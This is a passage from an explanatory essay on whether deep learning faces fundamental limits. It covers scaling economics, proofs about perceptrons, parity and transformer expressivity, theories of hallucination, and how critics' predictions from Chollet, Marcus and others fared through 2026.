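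Efficiency gains also weaken any forecast based on today's costs. Patel's optimist thought that developers could scale up GPT-4 by another factor of 10,000 before the cost reached 1 per cent of the world's economic output. If efficiency gains keep cutting the cost of a fixed task fourfold each year, the rate in the Google DeepMind report, they alone would cut it 10,000-fold in less than seven years. Patel himself saw a 70 per cent chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce human-level AI by 2040.

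Spending can't grow much faster than the economy for ever. If the most expensive training run cost $1 billion today and that figure tripled every year, it would reach $1 trillion, about 1 per cent of the world's output, in a little over six years. If developers could spend no more than that, the fourfold yearly gain in efficiency might still continue. The amount of training a developer could do would then grow about fourfold a year instead of twelvefold.

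On the 2024 re-estimate, halving the part of the loss that can still fall takes about 50 times as much computation. At twelvefold growth a year, that would take about 19 months, and at fourfold growth about 34. Reaching the limit on money would therefore slow progress considerably but not stop it. Progress would plateau only if efficiency also stopped improving, and nobody can know in advance how many discoveries will improve it.

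## Which limits have been proved, and do they bind real systems?

Mathematicians have proved several limits on neural networks, and each depends on an assumption about the network, its training or the task. A better method can ease a shortage of text, chips or money, but it can't overturn a correct proof. However, engineers can often build a system that doesn't meet the proof's assumptions, so the limit doesn't apply to it. Turbo codes passed the cutoff rate this way in the 1990s.

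### *Perceptrons*

The oldest of these limits concerns the perceptron, a neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. A single threshold unit produces its output. The unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold t and 0 otherwise.

A unit with two inputs can't compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Its weights w₁ and w₂ would have to meet four conditions:

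| Inputs | Right output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | t ≥ 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | w₁ > t |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | w₂ > t |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth condition.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved much more general results in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). In Rosenblatt's design, fixed detectors respond to parts of an image and send their outputs to the threshold unit. Minsky and Papert asked how much of the image a detector must cover for the unit to determine parity, meaning whether the number of black squares is odd.

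Suppose the image has n squares and no detector looks at more than k of them. Parity depends only on the number of black squares, so we can average the unit's sum over every rearrangement of the squares and still get the right answers. The average is a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of black squares. It has to cross the threshold every time that number rises by one, which makes n crossings. A polynomial of degree k crosses a given level at most k times, so k must be at least n. At least one detector therefore has to look at the whole image, although the detectors were meant to look only at parts of it.

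The proof assumes that only the last unit learns. Two extra units between the inputs and the output are enough to compute exclusive-or. One outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, the other outputs 1 only if both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could compute such functions, but they had no theorem about training these networks, and nobody had a good way to do it. They expected the extension to many layers to be "sterile", and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgement. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, an efficient way to compute the gradient for every layer, could train such networks, and exclusive-or was one of their examples.

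By then many people had read the book as a proof that neural networks were a dead end. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, describe its results on parity and connected shapes as a main cause of scepticism about neural networks in the 1970s. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in 1996 that this reading became the official one because symbolic AI was establishing itself as the dominant approach, and that researchers could have interpreted the theorems differently. The theorems are still true, but people mistakenly treated a guess about networks with many layers as part of the proof.

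### Parity and gradient descent

Backpropagation made small parity problems learnable, but large ones are still hard, such as the first section's lamp, which depends on a hidden group of 25 switches. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measured how much the gradient reveals about a hidden rule. If H is the set of possible rules, and no two of them are correlated, then

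variance of the gradient across the possible rules ≤ G² / |H|

Here |H| is the number of rules, and G measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. For the lamp, |H| is about 126 trillion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the right group is typically at most G divided by 11 million. Averaging over 1,000 random examples can leave sampling noise of about G/32, roughly 350,000 times larger. Reducing the noise to the size of the signal would take on the order of 126 trillion examples per step.

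The bound applies to a network of any design, so adding layers doesn't help. When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on this kind of problem, accuracy fell as they added inputs. With about 30 inputs, the network did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, turned parity into a picture-classification problem. They drew grids of 13 by 13 squares, coloured each square black with probability one half, and labelled each picture by whether the number of black squares was odd. A network with three hidden layers learned the labels of 1,000 training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. As with the lamp, algebra can recover the rule, and here it needs about 180 examples.

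In a parity problem, no partial clue is correlated with the answer. Abbe and Sandon explain informally why ordinary photographs are different. The objects in a photograph are correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights will probably respond slightly to that pixel, so gradient descent has something to improve.

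### How to get past the parity theorem

The theorem applies only when nobody knows the rule in advance. If the designer knows that every input affects the answer, a suitable architecture can make the task easy. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single-layer transformer can learn the parity of a whole string. Attention, which combines information from different tokens, can average over all positions at once, whereas the network that failed on the pictures had a separate weight for every square.

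The theorem is also about a gradient averaged over many examples. In a 2020 paper, Abbe and Sandon proved that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example, can learn anything that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parity. They choose the starting weights carefully so that the initial network works like a general-purpose computer, and each training step writes to its memory.

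Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to train a network this way, since you could run the other algorithm directly. But their result shows that, with the right starting weights and batch size, deep learning can learn any task that another efficient method can learn. Any proof that deep learning fails at such a task must therefore restrict the training procedure, and engineers may be able to change whatever it restricts.

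Abbe and Sandon also proved a negative result under such restrictions. Gradient descent on the full average, with a tiny amount of random noise, can't learn parity on n inputs in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps. With 1,000 inputs that is about 10³⁰ steps, more than anyone could run. With 50 inputs the bound is only 32 steps, and the theorem holds only when n is large enough, so we learn little from it about small problems.

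A third assumption is that the training data contain only the final answer. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) drops this assumption. Suppose the hidden group has 32 switches. The trainer gives the parity of each of 16 pairs, then combines those results in pairs, and so on, for a total of 31 steps. At each step, the network only has to find two relevant values. There are 1,225 possible pairs among 50 switches, so the useful part of the gradient can be about G/35. With the correct intermediate results in the training data, a one-layer transformer learns the whole rule in a single update.

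However, someone has to know the hidden group to write out those intermediate results. In much of ordinary life this isn't a problem. For example, maths textbooks show their working, and a teacher can mark each line.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had found the same effect in an experiment with images. Each example was a set of small images of single lines, and the answer depended on whether an odd number of the lines sloped downwards. A network trained only on the final answer made no progress when the sets were large, even after 20,000 updates. Networks also trained on the slope of each line did well after 2,500. So gradient descent can learn a long chain of steps with feedback on each one, but may fail completely with feedback only on the final answer.

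### Transformers that answer in one step

Other theorems establish limits on what a network can compute even with the best possible weights. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on all the tokens at once. This makes training fast on chips that do many calculations in parallel, but it allows only a short sequence of steps when each step needs the result of the one before.

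To make the limits precise, theorists compare transformers with circuits. A circuit is a set of simple gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a circuit of constant depth can imitate any transformer that answers at once, if the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only logarithmically with input length. Each gate in such a circuit checks whether enough of its inputs are on, much like Rosenblatt's unit. The problems these circuits can solve with a reasonable number of gates form a class called TC⁰.

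Suppose a dealer shuffles five cards according to a list of instructions, and the model has to give their final order. It could follow the list one instruction at a time, or it could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results, and so on. Pairing takes 10 rounds for a list of 1,000 instructions and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a network with a fixed number of layers will have too few for a long enough list. Theorists widely believe that no circuit in TC⁰ can do this task for lists of every length.

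Under standard conjectures, a transformer that answers at once can't always solve a set of linear equations exactly, tell whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together, or find a plan that reaches a goal. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the theorem behind these limits to far higher precision than anyone would use, so more exact arithmetic wouldn't remove them.

The theorem does not rule out success on inputs of practical size, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge. A transformer that used each of 40 layers for one round of pairing could handle a list of about a trillion shuffles. The theorem also concerns perfect solutions, so a model could be right nearly every time without contradicting it. Even so, the restriction seems to have affected real systems. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) cites experiments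 in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed at problems of this type, and GPT-4 did worse as the chain of dependent steps got longer.

Nobody has proved the conjectures, and proofs may be a long way off. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that proving a limit on encoders (transformers in which every token can draw on every other) would also prove a limit on a class of circuits that has resisted existing methods of proof. They say such a result would be a technical breakthrough. If theorists struggle to prove what one fully specified design can't compute, they are unlikely to have found a limit on all future designs, which is another reason to think the detection probability is low.

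### What chain of thought changes

Language models can write intermediate text, read it back and continue before answering. Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022 that their proof doesn't apply to a model that does this. In the card example, the model can write down the order of the cards after each shuffle, so each step involves just one shuffle, however long the list is.

The number of steps matters a great deal. The table below gives the main results Merrill and Sabharwal published in 2023 for an input of n tokens. These results assume the usual conjectures and slightly idealised transformers.

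| Intermediate tokens | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as the order of five cards |
| About n² | Find out whether a route connects two places on a map of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Everything a computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

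Li and colleagues proved a similar result, that a transformer with T intermediate steps can solve anything a circuit with T gates can. They also tested it by training small transformers on tasks that appear to need many steps in sequence, such as combining shuffles or repeatedly squaring a number. A few layers were enough when the transformers used intermediate steps, but without those steps they either needed many layers or failed altogether.

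Developers began using chain of thought before these proofs appeared, because it improved results, and most leading models now rely on it. In 2022 Merrill and Sabharwal had speculated that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, and that this might be a fundamental weakness of scaling. Chain of thought let developers add sequential computation without giving up parallel training. The model still learns from text in parallel, since all the tokens are available in advance, but it works in sequence when it answers.

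The remaining limit is partly one of resources. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a context window. If a task takes n² intermediate tokens for an input of n tokens, it fills that window once the input reaches about 500 tokens. A model can often handle longer inputs by writing a short program and running it, so that an ordinary computer does the steps.

These theorems also show only that suitable weights exist. Gradient descent might not find them, as the parity results illustrate. The experiments by Li and colleagues are therefore valuable, but they used large amounts of artificial data in which every intermediate step was correct. Internet text is less orderly.

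### No free lunch

Some theorems apply to every learning method. The best known are the "no free lunch" theorems that the physicist David Wolpert published in the 1990s. One of them shows that, averaged over all possible rules, every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen.

A lamp with three switches has eight possible settings. A learner sees whether the lamp is on or off in six of them and has to predict the other two. The lamp could behave in four ways in those two settings, and if all four are equally likely, any prediction will be right half the time on average. A method that predicts the opposite of what the pattern suggests therefore does as well as one that follows the pattern.

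The theorem depends on giving every rule equal weight, and nearly all possible rules are noise. There are 2^1000 ways to label 1,000 pictures "yes" or "no", and fewer than one in 10^270 of them can be described in 100 bits or less. Zhang and colleagues produced this kind of noise when they gave photographs random labels, but real categories follow patterns. The theorem explains why a learner must favor some rules over others, but it doesn't limit how well a learner can do if it favors the kinds of rules that real data follow.

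### Is it intractable to learn human behaviour?

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make the more ambitious claim that no practical method can find a program that behaves like a human noticeably more often than chance. They argue that this holds for anything as complex as human behaviour, even if an engineer can collect as many perfect examples of that behaviour as she likes. They prove that a fast method would also solve other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

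In a reply the same year, Michael Guerzhoy argued that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the examples. It assumes they could come from almost any source, including sources designed to be as hard to learn from as possible, so it rules out only a method that succeeds for all such sources. Human behaviour is one source, and van Rooij and colleagues don't show that it is among the hard ones.

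A problem can be hard in general but solvable in particular cases. No known method quickly finds the shortest route through every set of points, yet researchers have found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points. Guerzhoy thinks that repairing the proof would require an exact definition of "human-like" and an account of the learning system's built-in biases, neither of which anyone has.

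Language models provide some direct evidence too. They predict what people write far better than chance, so human writing can't be as hard to learn from as the worst cases in the proof, at least at the lengths that models handle. Some other part of human behaviour could still be too hard to learn well enough to replace a person, but showing that would need a separate argument.

### Must language models make things up?

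A language model hallucinates when it states something false as though it were true. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu and colleagues claim to prove that this is unavoidable. They extend the first section's argument that every possible model gets at least one question wrong to conclude that every model gets infinitely many wrong.

A model that makes mistakes infinitely often may still make them rarely. If it made mistakes only on questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it would make infinitely many, but only six in the first million questions. The proof also counts any answer other than the right one as a hallucination, including "I don't know". It therefore shows that no model can know everything, but not that a model must make things up.

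Adam Kalai and colleagues obtained a more useful result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of the share that is missing from it. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should be wrong about at least 20 per cent of birthdays.

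This limit is unusual because it includes a number that somebody could check against the training text. But it applies to a model that answers every question and whose probabilities match the statistics of its training text. Kalai and colleagues stress that a finished model need not hallucinate. For example, a program never hallucinates if it looks up answers in a database and replies "I don't know" when it finds none.

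They blame much of the remaining problem on the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model should guess even when it is only 10 per cent sure. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75 per cent sure. Developers can change how they score a test, but a model still has to learn how sure it should be.

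### Would the same argument rule out people?

One way to check a proposed limit is to ask whether the same reasoning would also rule out something people can do. If it would, the reasoning is flawed.

The no-free-lunch theorem does not show that deep learning has a ceiling below human ability, because it applies to people too. They also learn from a limited number of examples, and would do no better than chance in a world where every rule was equally likely. The proof by Xu and colleagues does not show such a ceiling either if a computer could in principle simulate a brain, because a simulated person would then be among the models the proof covers.

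Like transformers that answer in one step, people are limited in what they can work out quickly, and in both cases that limit is a poor guide to what they can do with more time. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to fire, so a person can get through perhaps a hundred steps in sequence in half a second. Hardly anyone can multiply two six-digit numbers in that time, but many people can do it with pencil and paper.

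Someone who believes in a limit can reply that brains and networks may differ in the way that matters. A brain doesn't start as a blank slate, and it probably doesn't learn by gradient descent. Systems made of similar parts can behave very differently if different processes connected those parts. So an argument about what gradient descent tends to find, such as the parity theorem, needn't apply to people.

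This is a fair answer, but it only saves the argument from refutation. It doesn't become evidence for a limit until someone identifies the difference and shows that it matters. Supporters of van Rooij and colleagues, for example, could say that evolution gave people a head start that no system learning from examples has. But if a head start can make the task manageable, engineers may be able to give one to a network, which is why Guerzhoy insists on taking a system's built-in preferences into account.

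Copying binary numbers is a simple example of a difference that does matter. Suppose engineers train a network to copy its input but show it only odd numbers, which all end in 1 in binary. Most people would guess the rule after a few examples and copy an even number correctly. In a fully connected network, where every unit has its own weight for every unit in the layer before, the last output can reach zero error by always being 1. Nothing in the training data corrects this, so the network may copy even numbers wrongly no matter how many odd ones it has seen.

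This weakness comes from the architecture as well as from gradient descent. A network that uses the same weights at every position has to treat the last digit like the others, so it will copy that digit correctly. Transformers share most of their weights across positions. Nobody has proved how often gradient descent will lead a large transformer to the general rule instead of a shortcut that fits its training text, so for now the only way to find out is to train one and test it.

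## How have earlier claims about deep learning's limits turned out?

Since at least 2017, critics have predicted that deep learning would fail at specific tasks, and most of the best-known predictions proved wrong within a few years. Claims that one way of training networks would bring diminishing returns have held up better. Some of the weaknesses critics described remain.

### Software from a product description

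In May 2017 François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, published *The limitations of deep learning* on the Keras blog. He wrote that even with millions of descriptions of software products, each paired with the source code engineers had written to match it, nobody could train a deep learning model to read a description and produce the code. He thought anything that needed reasoning or long-term planning was also beyond deep learning models, "no matter how much data you throw at them".

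Chollet made a geometric argument that networks could represent or learn only a narrow subset of all programs. A network turns its input into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions, and each layer moves that point smoothly. Gradient descent needs this smoothness because it can follow a slope only where small changes have small effects. Most programs aren't smooth, since changing one character can change everything a program does.

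Anyone can test the claim about software by giving a model a description and running the code it writes. Models can now write a lot of ordinary software this way. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model fixes real faults in existing programs, scores rose from 60 to nearly 100 per cent in one year, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). The faults come from public projects, so some of the fixes may have been in the models' training data, and fixing a program is easier than writing one. But models can also finish some software tasks that take a skilled person about a week.

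In his geometric argument, Chollet overlooked that a model can write a sorting program without being one. It only has to produce the program's text, which an ordinary computer then runs. He also pictured a network that learned only from pairs of descriptions and code, but developers pretrained their models on far more varied text and used the transformer, which Google researchers published a month after his post. A 2017 network trained only on the collection he imagined might well have failed.

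Chollet also distinguished "local generalization" (handling cases close to the training data) from "extreme generalization" (handling situations unlike anything seen before). He wrote that a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, while people can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts. A language model can now write down the necessary equations, but it learned them from people who had already done the physics. Testing for extreme generalization therefore requires problems whose solutions nobody has written down.

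### Marcus's ten concerns

In *Deep Learning* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and that reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI as flexible as a person, would require other techniques as well. He listed ten concerns. The last column below gives a rough judgement of how each stands in late 2026.

| Concern | Example | Position now |
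|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | Can't learn a new word from a definition | Partly overcome: models can use definitions, but pretraining takes trillions of tokens |
| Learns shallowly and transfers poorly | A program that played the video game Breakout failed when the paddle moved | Disputed |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchy | Clauses inside other clauses | Overcome in practice |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" | Mostly overcome for everyday text |
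| Isn't transparent | Billions of parameters without labels | Stands |
| Makes little use of prior knowledge | Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt? | Mostly overcome by pretraining |
| Can't inherently tell causes from correlations | Taller children know more words | Disputed |
| Presumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 flu season | Partly overcome: search tools supply new facts, but the weights stay fixed |
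| Gives answers that people can't fully trust | Stickers made a parking sign look like a refrigerator | Stands |
| Is hard to engineer with | No guarantees on unfamiliar data | Stands |

On this scoring, developers have largely dealt with three of the ten limits, three still stand, and four are in between. Nine of the paper's ten headings include the words "thus far", so Marcus was mostly describing the networks of 2018 rather than predicting what later ones would do.

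He went further on common sense, writing that such problems "essentially lie outside the scope of what deep learning is appropriate for". One of his examples is whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Chatbots now answer questions like this easily. Many experts shared his doubts. SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, a Vietnamese news article, reports that a 2021 study predicted AI would have difficulty developing common-sense reasoning, and that large language models proved the prediction wrong.

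Marcus traced many of his concerns to one weakness: networks do well close to their training data and break down further away. He based this on a 1997 experiment with the previous section's number-copying task. Small networks trained only on even numbers failed on every odd number, and adding more units or layers didn't help. Language models could still have this weakness even though they answer everyday questions well, because few of those questions are far from anything on the web. If so, developers overcame the lack of common sense by training on data that covers more of the world, and the models would still break down on unusual problems.

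Marcus also suggested ways forward, starting with unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data. Pretraining on text does this, so developers overcame some of the obstacles he identified with a method he had recommended.

In March 2022, Gary Marcus argued in the *Nautilus* essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that scaling laws were observations that might not hold forever, and that the measures that improved with scale did not capture real comprehension. GPT-4 came out a year later and was clearly better than GPT-3 at law exams, programming and ordinary conversation, so the title was a poor forecast. But his complaint that language models make things up still applies.

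### What the experts disagreed about

Lists like Marcus's reflect one person's views. For *Deep limitations?* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts, who together named 40 limitations of deep learning. She traced their disagreements to five open questions, about abstraction, generalisation, explanatory models, planning and intervention.

The question of planning has the clearest answer so far. The experts disagreed about whether planning would emerge in trained networks, but a model that works through a software task lasting several days has to plan in some sense. Developers got this result partly by rewarding models for completing tasks, so it isn't due to pretraining alone. Puzzles with unfamiliar rules can test abstraction, which means forming concepts that carry over to new settings.

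The other three are harder to settle. A network that answers questions about causes correctly may have a model of how the world works, or it may have learned the answers from what people have written. To tell which, an experimenter would have to ask about actions whose effects no text describes. Intervention raises the related question of whether a system can learn about causes from data that others have collected or has to act on the world itself. Reinforcement learning lets models act, but mostly inside software.

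### An estimate of 10^35 parameters

In March 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model they tested solved 6.9 per cent, while a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like maths solved about 40 per cent. The team estimated that, if the trend at the time continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40 per cent.

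Extrapolating from their results for different sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gives nearly the same figure. Accuracy rose from 5.4 per cent with 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9 per cent with 1.5 billion, or about 1.27 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, the remaining 33 points would take 26 more tenfold increases, and 1.5 billion × 10^26 is about 10^35.

Google's Minerva, a model with 540 billion parameters, scored 50.3 per cent in June 2022. Professional forecasters had expected the best score by then to be about 13 per cent. Google made Minerva by training an existing language model, PaLM, further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Minerva wrote out its working, and the researchers took its most common answer from many attempts at each problem. With a single attempt per problem, it scored 33.6 per cent.

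PaLM itself, with the same number of parameters, had scored only 8.8 per cent. The line through the GPT-2 results gives about 10 per cent for a model of that size. The comparison is loose, because the two teams trained and tested their models differently, but the estimate seems to have been roughly right about what size alone would achieve. It was badly wrong as a forecast of when a computer would solve 40 per cent of the problems, but Hendrycks and colleagues didn't present it as one. They wrote that progress would probably need new algorithms.

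### ARC-AGI, a test designed to expose a limit

In 2019 Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test the kind of generalisation he thought networks lacked. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored zero, and the much larger GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024. In December of that year OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with far more computation.

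ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with puzzles whose rules interact or depend on context. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported a top score of 3.0 per cent among leading models. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported 92.5 per cent for a model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series.

The puzzles used for the official scores are not public, so models could not simply have memorised the answers, but they may have been trained on similar puzzles. Models receive each puzzle as numbers that stand for colours. The foundation's review of the 2025 contest described a Google model that used the right colour names in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which number meant which colour. The foundation took this as a strong sign that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. It concluded that reasoning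 models do well where they have enough relevant knowledge and a way to check answers.

A high score is therefore weaker evidence of extreme generalisation than it looks, but it does refute the idea that networks can't do such puzzles at all. Chollet has proposed a more demanding criterion for AGI, which is that nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Passing any one test isn't enough to meet that criterion, and the foundation builds a new test when models do well on the current one.

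### Reports of a wall

In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that larger pretraining runs were producing smaller gains than the leading companies had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on social media that there was no wall, and the company announced o3 a month later.

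The reports were largely right about pretraining. As developers turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, they got gains that would otherwise have needed much larger models. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model of similar scale without reasoning would have needed ten times as much training computation to match a reasoning model on three science and mathematics tests, including MATH. But readers who took the reports to mean that AI as a whole was about to stall were proved wrong within weeks.

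The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 renewed doubts about how much further deep learning could improve. Many users thought it only slightly better than earlier models, Marcus called it underwhelming, and Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* whether AI might not get much better than this. The disappointment was little evidence about the limits of larger pretraining, since GPT-5 had probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5. Over the next year, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 16 per cent to 92.5 per cent, and the software tasks that models could complete went from ones that take a person a few hours to ones that take about a week.

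### If the method changes, was the limit real?

Critics and enthusiasts can both claim that the same results proved them right. GPT-4o's score of 5 per cent on ARC puzzles supports the claim that larger models trained only to predict text would not solve them. But o3's results refute the broader claim that deep learning would not solve them, because reasoning models are also deep learning models.

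Models that use tools are harder to judge. Marcus has long favoured hybrid systems that combine networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. In a 2025 essay he argued that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated this approach, because they did better when they could write and run code. The interpreter that runs the code is symbolic, which partly supports him, but the model learned through gradient descent to write the program and decide when to run it. One way to estimate how much each part contributes is to remove the tool and measure how far the score falls. If it falls from 90 to 85 per cent, most of the performance came from the network, whereas a fall to 20 would support Marcus.

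Some claims about deep learning's limits can't be proved wrong because of how they define their terms. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten agreed that large language models (LLMs) are intrinsically limited, but thought that current AIs are no longer LLMs. If a system stops counting as an LLM whenever it passes a supposed limit, no success can disprove that limit. Similarly, someone who counts any future computer program as deep learning can say that deep learning has no limits, whatever happens to neural networks.

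How to score a claim depends on the decision it was meant to inform. A laboratory considering a much larger GPT-2 in 2021 should have taken the MATH estimate seriously, because the extra size would have helped very little. But the estimate was useless to a publisher of maths textbooks that needed to know when any program would be able to do the homework. A fair test therefore fixes the method, the task and the date in advance, and few of the famous claims specified all three.

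### What the sceptics say now

Most prominent sceptics now doubt LLMs more than they doubt neural networks. According to Scott Alexander's essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Yann LeCun thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning but won't be LLMs, while Marcus expects them to combine ideas from deep learning with something else.

Sutskever, who now runs his own company, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. He thinks that models generalise far worse than people and that this is a fundamental problem, but he expects researchers to solve it, perhaps within 5 to 20 years. Yoshua Bengio thinks progress could stall but does not predict that it will. The *International AI Safety Report* that he chairs, published in February 2026, says progress could plausibly slow, continue steadily or accelerate before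 2030.

The Stanford panel behind the AI100 report of November 2026 has similarly mixed views. It warns that scaling is running short of data and computing power, but it also says that few people predicted five years ago where AI would be today (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). It expects the next five years to be just as surprising if the current pace continues, and Constantin quotes its prediction that the report "will be out of date by the time you read it". Its warning about scaling is therefore not a forecast of a general stall.

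Most experts didn't foresee the success of large language models. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the panel, says in SVVN that nobody did, but that is slightly too strong, because researchers at OpenAI published a scaling law in 2020 and the company then bet heavily on it. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Wooldridge, asks why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go.

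### Which doubts are still open?

People learn from far less data than networks do. A child has heard on the order of 100 million words by the age of 13, whereas DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than 10,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, since children also see and touch things, and their brains evolved to learn. Still, it is the best evidence for Sutskever's view. The difference matters most where data are scarce, such as when a company needs its model to handle a problem that has come up only twice.

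Models' reliability has improved less than their ability. Marcus cited a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added an irrelevant sentence to passages that models had to answer questions about. Average accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 per cent. Current models resist this trick much better, but their failures are still hard to predict. Naam says internal data from Google and OpenAI show that real work is messier than benchmarks, and that models manage much shorter tasks than the best-known forecasts imply.

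The cost of longer reasoning is also in dispute. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that developers get poor returns from reinforcement learning, and that it takes about 10,000 times more of it to match what a model gains from 100 times more computation at the time of answering. Developers pay for that extra computation on every answer, while the cost of training is spread across all of them. If training costs $100 million and the model answers a billion questions, training adds 10 cents to the cost of each answer, whereas an extra dollar of reasoning per answer would cost $1 billion in total. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, that there is little data on reinforcement learning, and that training has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. If Ord is right, the method that replaced larger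 pretraining may become too expensive to scale further fairly soon.

Another proposed limit concerns continual learning, which means learning from experience while in use, as an employee does. Developers normally freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so the model can keep notes or reread earlier text, but its work doesn't change its weights. In an article discussed by commenters on Astral Codex Ten, the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a system that learned by imitating people can't become a true continual learner. One commenter doubted that the barrier was technical and thought it was mostly economic, because each company would need its own copy of the model and would lose what that copy had learned whenever the developer released a better version.

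Continual learning could also be useless if it is too slow. Another commenter asked what it would be like to work with a system that learned a hundred times more slowly than a person. If an employee needs 5 to 10 demonstrations of a task, the system would need 500 to 1,000. Nobody would put up with that, so continual learning may depend on first making learning more efficient.

### How long would a real limit delay progress?

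Alexander thinks that even if the sceptics are right that LLMs can't reach AGI, it doesn't follow that AGI is far away. When he wrote, the transformer was nine years old and modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, was sixteen. Using Lindy's law, he gives an even chance of another advance as big as the transformer within nine years, and of one as big as deep learning within sixteen. The same law gives a 25 per cent chance of each arriving in less than a third of that time, which is three years for the first and about five for the second.

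Alexander doesn't mention that the same rule also gives each wait a 25 per cent chance of being more than three times as long, which would be over 27 and 48 years respectively. He thinks the rule is too pessimistic, because AI has far more researchers than it used to and AI systems will increasingly help them. But the rule estimates when some advance of that size will arrive, and that advance might not be the one needed for AGI. If only one in three such advances supplied what was missing, the expected delay would be much longer.

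He also argues that a new method would catch up quickly. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because developers had to scale up. They now have the computers. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories tried out ideas they already have, after which progress would resume.

The arrival of reasoning models fits this account well. OpenAI released o1 two months before the reports that scaling had hit a wall, so the replacement was ready before most people knew it was needed. But Alexander also says that leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving. If so, the alternatives may be immature when the laboratories need them. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought the companies were already working hard on every available approach, but agreed that they wouldn't search with full effort until scaling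 hit a wall. Sometimes no replacement is ready, as chip makers found when clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s.

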